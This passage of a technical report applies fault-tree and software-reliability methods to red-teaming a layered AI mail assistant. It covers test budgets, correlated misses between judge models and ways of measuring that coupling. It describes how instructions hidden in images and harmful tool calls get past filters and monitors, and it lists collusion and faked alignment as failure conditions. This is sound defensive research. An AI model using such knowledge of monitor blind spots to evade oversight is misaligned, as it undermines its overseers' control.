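| C2 | 98 | 0.0511 | 18.98 | 60.86 | 25.94 | 71.96 |
| C3 | 102 | 0.0234 | 9.79 | 20.89 | 10.37 | 21.99 |
| C4 | 194 | 0.0289 | 37.56 | 128.98 | 27.83 | 98.05 |
| C5 | 78 | 0.0852 | 14.72 | 55.72 | 17.45 | 60.36 |
| Total | 592 | | 100 | 366 | 100 | 351 |

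Testing each component for 20 days finds 343 faults, according to the paper. In the best split, testing is still finding about 1.9 faults a day in every component when it stops. C4 gets the most time because it has many faults and testing uses them up slowly. C3 also has over 100 faults, but they are so hard to find that it gets less than 10 days.

The published comparison overstates the advantage of the best split. With the values in the table, 27.83 days on C4 should find about 107 faults, not 98. The totals for the other two splits match a detection rate for C4 of 0.0253, not the printed 0.0289. Using 0.0289 throughout gives about 366 faults for the best split, 360 for the split by size and 352 for equal shares. The best split's gain falls from 7% to 4% over equal shares, and from 4% to less than 2% over the split by size.

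### Adding weights for importance

A fault in a component with a backup usually does less harm than a fault in a component without one. To allow for this, the analyst can multiply each component's faults by an importance weight v. The best effort for each component is then ln(vab/λ)/b, with a new value of λ. If the faults in C3 count double, its share in the example rises from about 10 days to 29. C4 drops from 38 days to 29, and C1, C2 and C5 get about 16, 14 and 12 days.

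A component's share of the test budget depends on its weight relative to the others. Huang, Lo and colleagues, in *Optimal Allocation of Testing Resources for Modular Software Systems*, divided about 50,000 units of effort among ten modules under several sets of weights. Module 9 got nothing when its weight was 1.0 but 6,046 units when its weight was 0.9, because the weights of several other modules had fallen much further. Xie and Yang (2001), in *Optimal testing-time allocation for modular systems*, maximise operational reliability itself and test how sensitive the allocation is to the model's parameters.

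A fault tree is a natural source of weights. If the developers removed every weakness in a component of the mail assistant, the hazard probability would fall by Bp. If we assume for simplicity that each weakness in a component accounts for an equal part of p, the weight v of one weakness is Bp/a, so va = Bp.

Suppose also that b is 0.002 for every component, so that each test finds about 0.2% of the remaining weaknesses. The 2,000 tests would then divide as follows:

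| Component | Tests for measurement | Tests for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 397 | 605 |
| Main model | 577 | 605 |
| Each judge | 202 | 280 |
| Uncovered routes | 623 | 231 |

The uncovered routes fall from first place to last when the goal changes from measuring the hazard to reducing it. Measuring it takes many tests of these routes because a small error in u has a large effect on the estimate, but closing them all would remove only about half the hazard.

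These figures are approximate because they add the benefits of separate repairs, although the tree multiplies many of the probabilities. The equal detection rates are also unrealistic, since an engineer can find uncovered routes much faster by checking the list of tools. A sensible team would check the list first, then divide its repair tests among the filter, the main model and the judges.

### Does retraining remove faults?

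Huang and colleagues explicitly assume in their model that developers immediately remove the fault behind each failure and introduce no new ones. This is optimistic even for ordinary software. Pietrantuono describes other growth models in which repairs can introduce faults, and warns that a team whose process changes suddenly may have too little relevant history for any of these models to make much sense.

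The assumptions fit the mail assistant's gateway fairly well, because a route stays closed once a programmer has connected it to the judges. They fit the filter less well, because when it misses an instruction in an image, the developers have no line of code to correct. They can add similar images to its training data, but the retrained filter may also behave differently on other inputs.

In the earlier example, the filter misses 5% of instructions in email bodies, 10% in attachments and 40% in images. Suppose retraining halves the miss rate for images but raises the rate for attachments to 15%. The weighted miss rate falls only from 0.10 to 0.095, but the hazard probability falls by about 20% if the judges' miss rates and the share of uncovered routes stay the same. This is because the main model follows instructions in images more often than those in email bodies or attachments, and half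 as many image instructions now reach it. Counting the image failures as "fixed faults" would not have shown the higher miss rate for attachments or the drop in hazard probability.

Dong and colleagues use a fault tree in a way that suits retraining better. They work down from an acceptable risk for the whole system to a reliability target for the learned component, and note that developers may have to retrain the component several times to reach it. A team using this method would treat each retrained version as a new component and measure it again. It could still use a growth curve to decide where to look for failures, but not to forecast the next version's reliability.

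Using the curve also requires values for a and b, which software teams estimate from earlier releases. A red team could roughly estimate b by recording how quickly new types of failure appear in a trial search. It would have to count types rather than individual failures, because a thousand rewordings of one successful attack might all disappear after one round of training.

### How well have these methods been tested?

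Pietrantuono reviewed 68 studies of test allocation published between 1987 and 2017. The field turns out to have many formulas and little evidence from practice:

| Feature | Studies out of 68 |
|---|---|
| No model of how the components fit together | 36 |
| One allocation, with no revision during testing | 56 |
| Real data | 20 |
| Check of sensitivity to the parameters | 23 |
| Use in practice | 7 |

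The 36 studies without a model of the system's architecture would treat a fault in one of two judges like a fault in the filter, unless someone added weights by hand. The rest usually weighted each component by how often the system uses it. Only three studies accounted for fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working after one of its parts fails. Fault tolerance is the most important feature to include for an assistant guarded by several layers of checks.

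Pietrantuono explains that trials are expensive because a company needs failure data from one release to plan the testing of the next, and then has to compare the results with those of an ordinary plan. Most researchers have used invented numbers instead, which can show that a formula finds the best split under its own assumptions, but not that a real team would find more faults by following it.

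The closest match to this problem comes from ordinary software engineering. *Architecture-Guided Test Resource Allocation Via Logic* (Eberhart, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) presents Astrahl, a tool that proposes how to divide a test budget. The user supplies a fault tree, the current confidence in each component, and a curve for how that confidence grows with testing. Different components can have different curves, so the tool does not depend on the Goel-Okumoto model, and a team can run it again as results arrive.

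Astrahl records a team's confidence in a component as two numbers, one for its confidence that the component works and one for its confidence that it doesn't. The remainder is ignorance. In the paper's example, a system needs both its software, with values 0.5 and 0.2, and its hardware, with values 0.3 and 0.01. The confidence that the system works is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the confidence that it fails is 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.208. The remaining 0.642 is ignorance. The paper mentions machine learning as an example of a component whose reliability is hard to prove. But its rules assume that the basic events are independent, so a plan for two similar judges would have the same weakness as the square-root formula.

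### No complete trial on an AI system

No published study appears to have used a fault tree to divide a red-teaming budget among the components of an AI system, though researchers have tried most parts of this method separately.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) is the closest work on budgeting. It compares ways of ordering 30 known attacks when a tester has only five attempts per harmful request. Against GPT-5.2, ordering the attacks by their past success rates produced at least one success for 77% of requests. Letting a language model adjust the order to suit each request raised this to 79%. Past success rates were a worse guide once the researchers added certain defences, and with one of these defences the language model's ordering raised the success rate of the first attempt by 19 percentage points. The study divides attempts among attacks on one combination of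 model and defence, so it does not help a team choose between testing the filter and testing a judge.

Other work uses trees but does not divide a test budget. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, draw trees of the ways to attack a healthcare assistant, score how easy each path is to exploit and compare sets of defences by cost. They budget for controls, such as stronger authentication, rather than for tests. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts failure modes and effects analysis to decide which of the AI agent failures already found by monitoring need human attention first.

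The lack of a trial fits a wider pattern described in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues that AI red teams focus too much on the model and do little structured analysis of who might attack the system and how. Teams that test computer networks use such analysis to decide where to spend limited effort, and the paper recommends that AI teams do the same. A red team needs to break its system into components before it can divide a budget among them.

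A fair trial would compare a planned split with equal shares on the same system and check both against a much larger set of tests. If the true difference in standard error were 9%, as in the mail assistant, researchers would have to run each plan several hundred times to detect it reliably. They could do this without repeating the tests for every run by recording the results of many thousands of component tests once, then drawing random samples of 2,000 from the records under each plan. A trial of repair would take much more work, because the developers would have to fix or retrain the components after every round.

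## Why learned components fail together

The budget formulas treat the mail assistant's two judges as independent. Each judge misses 10.5% of harmful calls, so if they were independent, both would miss 1.1% of them. But even judges from different companies, with different prompts and no common code, could still miss the same calls, because some harmful calls are harder to recognise than others.

### Hard inputs

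In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of all the programs such teams might produce that fail on x. The probability p that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use.

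Now choose two programs separately. On any one input, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program does not affect the choice of the other. The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ². A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Because a variance cannot be negative, separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. The paper illustrates this with two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

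The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose a fifth of harmful calls have an even chance of getting past each judge, and the rest almost never do:

| Harmful calls | Share | Each judge misses | Both judges miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 80% | 0.00625 | 0.00004 |
| All | 100% | 0.105 | 0.050 |

Each judge still misses 10.5% of calls, but both miss the same call about 5.0% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their misses were independent. The difference, 0.039, is the variance of the difficulty. When judge 1 misses a call, judge 2's chance of missing it rises from 10.5% to about 48%. This raises the mail assistant's hazard probability to 0.00030, nearly three times the baseline.

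Within each row of the table, multiplying the two miss rates still gives the correct probability that both judges miss. A team that could sort calls by difficulty could test the judges separately on each class, multiply their miss rates within it, and take a weighted average of the results. The classes used earlier (email bodies, attachments and images) might capture some of the difficulty, but any variation in difficulty within a class would still make the product too low.

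Very reliable components can also fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote of five such programs would reduce failures by more than five orders of magnitude if the programs failed independently, but it reduces them by only about two under the example's assumptions about how much inputs vary in difficulty. If more than half of all programs fail on a given input, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

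The formula gives an average over all the pairs that might have been chosen, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that both programs come from the same kind of development. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Littlewood and Miller later extended the formula to programs from different kinds of development. In the extended version, the added term is the covariance of two difficulties, one for each kind of development, which can be negative. If the hard fifth of calls for judge 2 did not overlap with the hard fifth for judge 1, only about 0.13% of harmful calls would be missed by both judges, far fewer than if their misses were independent.

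### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

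The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

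The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This second fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Separate teaching at the two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since all the common faults the researchers had examined involved programs from both universities.

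Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones, so the shared ones survive. If the same is true of judges, a red team that repairs their separate weaknesses could lower both miss rates but leave most of the joint misses in place, which would make the judges' failures more strongly coupled.

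The paper reports an experiment on one small application and does not generalise from it. It concludes that calculations must allow for dependent failures, but does not claim that using several versions never works.

### Diversity can help without independence

A second component can be worth having even if it shares many of the first one's failures. In the example with hard and easy calls, adding judge 2 cuts the share of calls that get through from 10.5% to 5.0%, a reduction of about half. If the judges failed independently, the reduction would be about 90%.

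Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, did a similar calculation for Knight and Leveson's programs. They averaged over every group of three and found that a majority vote failed 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program.

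They also looked at an experiment with 20 programs in six simulated environments, some with faulty sensors. The improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times and tended to be smaller in environments where the individual programs were more reliable. The Knight-Leveson data mostly showed the opposite trend when the researchers removed the best programs one by one. They therefore rejected a claim that several ordinary versions are always a better investment than one excellent version. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), the same researchers say there is clear evidence of some gain from diversity but no agreement on how much. An engineer has to assess the dependence between versions in each system, which the researchers describe as hard.

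### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models have even more in common than students on similar courses, since developers train many of them on overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Their measure was how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong:

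| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, and when both were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A team that picks judges from different vendors may therefore not be getting different models.

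A fault tree needs the probability that two judges are both wrong about a call, which these percentages don't measure. A judge can only pass or block a call, so two judges that are both wrong about it always agree. High agreement can also have causes other than similarity between the models. Some wrong options are plausible enough to mislead even dissimilar models, and if the answer key contains an error, the most accurate models will tend to give the same "wrong" answer.

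Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the same company as the grader. If the mail assistant's team graded its main model with a close relative, it might miss some of the failures.

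### Programs written by models

Three studies from 2026 repeat the older work on software using programs that language models wrote. In the broadest, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the remaining programs. A program or a vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

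The researchers calculated how much reliability each vote would gain if failures were independent and all tests equally hard, then measured how much of that gain it achieved:

| How the voting group was chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
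| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt style barely helped. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. Even the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached only 0.97, less than the 0.98 GPT-OSS reached alone.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. Those programs used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A red team that counted the 16 patterns as separate weaknesses would overestimate how different the programs were.

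Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reran the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

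Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The task is to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle can be much larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. Some other failures came from an ambiguous specification of how to compare angles.

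Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs voting together. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting did little to correct the shared geometric mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

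Almeida and colleagues studied pairs that fail only if both programs fail, which is the same arrangement as the mail assistant's two judges. They collected thousands of programs by people and by 14 language models for three short arithmetic problems. For each kind of pair, they divided the average failure probability of one program by that of the pair. On one problem, with programs that failed on average once in 10,000 tests, the results were:

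| Pair | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|
| Two programs by people | 168 times |
| Two programs by models | 3,345 times |
| One by a person and one by a model | 6,342 times |
| Two independent programs | 10,000 times |

In some groups of programs for this problem, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the human and model programs tended to fail on different tests. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models.

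This might be a reason for the mail assistant's team to replace one judge with a human reviewer. But these programmers had never seen a model's answer, while a reviewer who sees the other judge's verdict first may follow it, as the inexperienced radiologists often did, and lose much of the advantage of being human.

The study's largest improvements also call for caution. To reach very low average failure rates, the researchers removed the least reliable programs step by step, until most of those left were perfect and the result depended on a few flawed ones. One pairing of human programs with those from smaller models showed an improvement of more than 2.9 million times, but the paper calls this deceptive because the human program provided almost all of the pair's reliability.

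### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most clearly about whether using different programming languages helps. Ron and colleagues found that changing the language gave little protection. Within each of their three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs, and these must have been nearly the same inputs each time because the total was only 429. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit. Almeida and colleagues found a very large one. At a failure rate of 0.00005, their pairs of model-written C++ and Java programs improved on a single program by more than 44,000 times, compared with the 20,000 times expected if the programs failed independently.

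The kind of mistake may explain part of this. A programmer who calculates the wrong circle will be wrong in any language, but whether a program runs out of time or exceeds the largest number a variable can hold may depend on the language. The different ways of measuring the benefit also matter, since Almeida's ratios can become very large when few flawed programs remain. In any case, a team cannot assume that two judges will fail differently just because they differ superficially.

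The studies also seem to disagree about better models because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models got wrong and found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both programs fail with the number expected by chance, in standard deviations, and found that stronger models fail on more distinctive sets of tests.

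Nogueira's score also tends to be lower when one program fails much more often than the other. On a problem with ten tests, two programs that both fail only test 1 get a score of 3. If one of them instead fails tests 1 to 5, the score is 1, even though the weaker program still shares every failure of the stronger one. This could explain some of the apparent distinctiveness of strong models, but probably not all of it, because the pair of models with the lowest score also captured an unusually large share of the possible gain from voting, 0.59 with three programs.

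Studies disagree about whether voting is worthwhile mostly because they use different baselines. Ron and colleagues compare the vote with an average program, and Nogueira and colleagues compare it with the best model. A vote can easily beat the average program and lose to the best model, as it did in the chemical-hazard pipeline described earlier. For the mail assistant, the relevant comparison is between two judges and the best single judge the team could buy for the same money.

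### Telling the causes apart

The mail assistant's judges could be coupled for at least five reasons, which call for different repairs. To find out which matters, the team could run the judges on a fixed set of harmful calls, change one thing at a time and see whether the joint misses fall:

| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Some calls are hard for everyone | Have people judge the same calls without seeing the verdicts | People miss the same calls, and the coupling shrinks among calls of similar difficulty |
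| Similar training data | Use a judge whose developers trained it on different data | Joint misses fall, mainly on calls that people find easy |
| Same base model | Rebuild one judge on another base model with the same prompt | Joint misses fall |
| Same prompt | Write one judge's instructions afresh | Joint misses fall on calls that the old wording excused |
| Same upstream evidence | Show one judge the original document instead of the main model's summary | Joint misses fall where the summary was misleading |

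Each change may also make a judge better or worse overall, so the team should compare the joint miss rate with the product of the judges' new miss rates, not just count the joint misses.

Counting joint misses without changing the system cannot identify their cause. In the earlier example, the two judges jointly missed 5.0% of calls because some calls were hard. A shared weakness in the base model could produce the same figures. If both judges always missed a certain 4.6% of calls and independently missed 6.1% of the rest, each would miss 10.5% and both would miss 5.0%. Moving one judge to an unrelated base model with the same overall miss rate would distinguish the two causes. Joint misses would fall to 1.1% if the shared weakness caused them, but stay at 5.0% if hard calls did.

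Training data is the hardest cause to isolate, because companies rarely disclose enough about it and models trained on different data usually differ in other ways too. Almeida and colleagues suggest that overlapping public code explains why models make similar programming mistakes, but their experiment did not vary the training data. The evidence about shared base models is stronger. In Nogueira's study, all twelve models did better when voting with other models than with copies of themselves.

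The weak effect of prompts in that study does not show that judges can safely share a prompt. The researchers varied the style, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution, but gave every model the same problem statement. A judge's prompt usually contains the rules for what counts as harmful, so it is closer to a specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to ambiguous specifications. If both judges' instructions leave it unclear whether forwarding a contract to a new address is allowed, asking one judge to reason step by step may not help.

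### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) addresses the same question for alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers often plan to combine several techniques so that one can work if another fails. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with probability one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always failed under the same conditions.

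Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Developers are unwilling to accept its cost.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many others.
- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

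They then judge, from the literature and their own reasoning, which techniques are vulnerable to which conditions. Their table gives these totals:

| Technique | Basic idea | Vulnerable to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Reward answers that people prefer | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Reward answers that another model prefers | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
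| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Build a model that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques need few extra resources and fit current training methods, but they share five weaknesses, so combining them would add less protection than combining three independent techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness they clearly share in the table is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

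This argument is conceptual rather than empirical. A mark in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition, so two techniques with the same mark need not fail together. The table also gives no probabilities for the conditions. Some of the overlap results from how Dung and Mai chose the conditions. They deliberately included general ones that might affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, such as the possibility that debaters find lies easier to defend than the truth. They call the analysis exploratory, and a few entries are inconsistent. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

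A red team could still use the same table layout. For the mail assistant, the rows would be the filter, the main model and the judges, and the columns would be base models, prompts, sources of evidence and types of difficult input. Two components with marks in the same column would be candidates for testing on the same inputs.

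## Measuring shared failures and revising the budget

A team can measure how often two components fail together without knowing why. For the mail assistant's judges, the team collects harmful calls, gives every call to both judges, and counts the calls that both judges pass. It then compares this count with the number expected if the judges failed independently.

### Counting joint misses

Yang, whose study supplied the judges' miss rate of 0.105, made this comparison for five gates, which are components that decide whether an AI agent's action may run. The test set held 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 harmful ones that should be blocked. One gate was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns. The other four, the judges, were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each gate could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (refer the action to a person). In the main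 count, a gate missed a harmful action if it returned "allow" or "warn".

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Their answers overlapped like this:

| | Opus catches it | Opus misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku catches it | 471 | 30 |
| Haiku misses it | 30 | 29 |

If the two judges' misses were independent, they would miss about 59 × 59/560 ≈ 6 actions in common, or 1.1%. They actually missed 29 in common, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 7.4%. The rule layer missed 75 actions (13.4%), but Opus also missed only 7 of them (1.3% of all actions), close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

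Fisher's exact test shows whether chance could explain such a difference. It keeps each gate's number of misses fixed and calculates how often a random shuffle of those misses would produce at least as much overlap. Yang found significant coupling in all six pairs of judges and in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rule layer.

A smaller set of 200 harmful calls can reveal strong coupling between judges, but it can't measure that coupling precisely. Suppose the mail assistant's two judges each pass 21 of the 200 calls, and both pass 10 of the same calls. If their misses were independent, both would pass about 2 of the same calls, and an overlap of 10 or more would occur only about three times in a million. But the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

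To measure shared failures, testers have to run the same inputs through both components. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* warns against attacking each defence separately and then correlating the results, because the prompt that defeats one defence may be quite different from the prompt that defeats another. Correlating separate attacks shows which harmful requests an attacker can get past each defence, but the fault tree calculation requires the probability that a single input gets past both.

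The next step is to group calls by difficulty and multiply the judges' miss rates within each group, as described earlier. Any joint misses beyond the number this predicts need another explanation. The team can score a call's difficulty by the share of judges that miss it, but it has to exclude the two judges being compared. Otherwise, every call they both miss would look difficult by definition.

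The result depends heavily on which other components are available to score difficulty. When Yang used the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses in the main count. Adding the rule layer as a scorer lowered this to 32%, because the rule layer's misses reveal little about which actions are hard for a judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, allowing for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between defences on one target model but only 34% on another.

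Stratifying is useful even if the cause of the coupling is unclear, because the joint miss rate depends on the mix of calls. In the earlier example, a fifth of harmful calls were hard, and both judges missed the same 5.0% of all calls. If hard calls became twice as common, the joint miss rate would rise to 10% with no change in either judge.

### Three scales for coupling

The first scale is the correlation φ (phi) between the two components' misses. It is 0 for independent components and 1 for components that always miss the same inputs. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

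P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For Haiku and Opus, φ is 0.43.

The second scale, the beta factor (β), comes from the analysis of common-cause failures. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and calls it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model assumes that the shared cause always makes every component fail and that the remaining failures are independent.

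The shared part can be calculated from the inputs that both components catch. If the shared cause strikes with probability c, both catch an input only when the cause is absent and neither fails separately. It follows that

c = 1 − (catch rate 1 × catch rate 2)/(share that both catch)

Haiku and Opus each caught 89.5% of the 560 harmful actions, and 471 of the actions (84.1%) were caught by both. So c is 1 − 0.800/0.841 ≈ 0.048, and β is 0.048/0.105 ≈ 0.46. For two components with the same miss rate p, β = φ/(1 − p(1 − φ)), so β and φ are nearly equal when misses are rare.

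A β of 0.46 is very high by engineering standards. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 37-question checklist from the safety standard IEC 61508, which gives values from 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units of a safety system and from 0.01 to 0.10 for sensors and valves. An older checklist gives 0.30 when every question gets the worst answer. A team that took β for its judges from either checklist would understate the coupling between the judges.

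Yang introduced the third scale, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the components' geometric mean miss rate, g:

n = ln P(both miss)/ln g

For Haiku and Opus this is ln 0.052/ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rule layer and Opus together were equivalent to 2.06 layers. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek judge, for example, were equivalent to 1.26 layers when "review" counted as a miss.

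For two judges that each miss 10.5% of harmful calls, the scales correspond as follows. The last column puts each pair into the mail assistant's tree:

| φ | β | Equivalent layers | Both miss | Hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.000105 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 0.020 | 0.000151 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 0.039 | 0.000244 |
| 0.43 (Haiku and Opus) | 0.46 | 1.32 | 0.052 | 0.000307 |
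| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.000570 |

These conversions hold only when the components have equal miss rates. Suppose one component misses half of all harmful inputs, including all of the 5% that the other misses. The two are as strongly coupled as their miss rates allow, but φ is only 0.23 and the pair still counts as 1.62 layers. Yang therefore publishes the lowest possible number of layers beside each result. Tunctürk and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the shared part c by the better component's failure rate, which gives 1 in this example.

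None of the three numbers predicts how much a third judge would add. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) shows this for reviewers that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44, so that 4.9% of faults get past any two of them. If a shared weakness causes the overlap, 4.65% get past three reviewers and 4.64% get past nine. If faults instead vary smoothly in difficulty, 3.2% get past three and 0.94% get past nine. Data on pairs fit both explanations equally well, so a β calculated from a pair is an upper limit on the shared weakness.

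To tell them apart, a team needs to run at least three judges on the same calls. In Yang's data, Sonnet caught only 3 of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus both missed. This pattern looks more like a shared weakness, although Sonnet was also the least accurate of the four judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item on average in the whole test.

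### Accuracy and added protection

Developers usually judge a gate by its own miss rate. Yang tested whether this predicts what the gate adds to a system that already has three judges. For each of the four possible trios, Yang counted the harmful actions that got past all three judges but not past the new gate, then added the four counts together. In these figures, "review" counts as a miss:

| Gate added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, summed over four trios |
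|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 0.139 | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 0.111 | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 0.133 | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 0.857 | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer caught nearly four times as many of the actions that the trios of judges let through. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth without adding any protection, because all four judges already caught almost all of the additional actions those rules caught. The list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

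The mail assistant's developers should first repair the 29 of Haiku's 59 misses that Opus shared, because a call runs only if both judges pass it. Fixing only the other 30 would halve Haiku's miss rate without making the pair any safer on these actions.

### Calls marked for review

GPT-5.5 answered "review" to 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while no other gate did so more than 17 times. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the most accurate judge if these "review" answers count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and was ordinary if they count as misses. Yang found five conclusions that changed with this choice, and counting "review" as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 in all five.

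The right choice depends on what happens after a judge marks an action for review. Suppose the mail assistant used GPT-5.5 and Haiku as its judges and held any action marked "review" until the user approved or rejected it. In Yang's data, both judges allowed 6 of the 560 actions. In another 25 cases, neither judge blocked the action, but at least one marked it for review.

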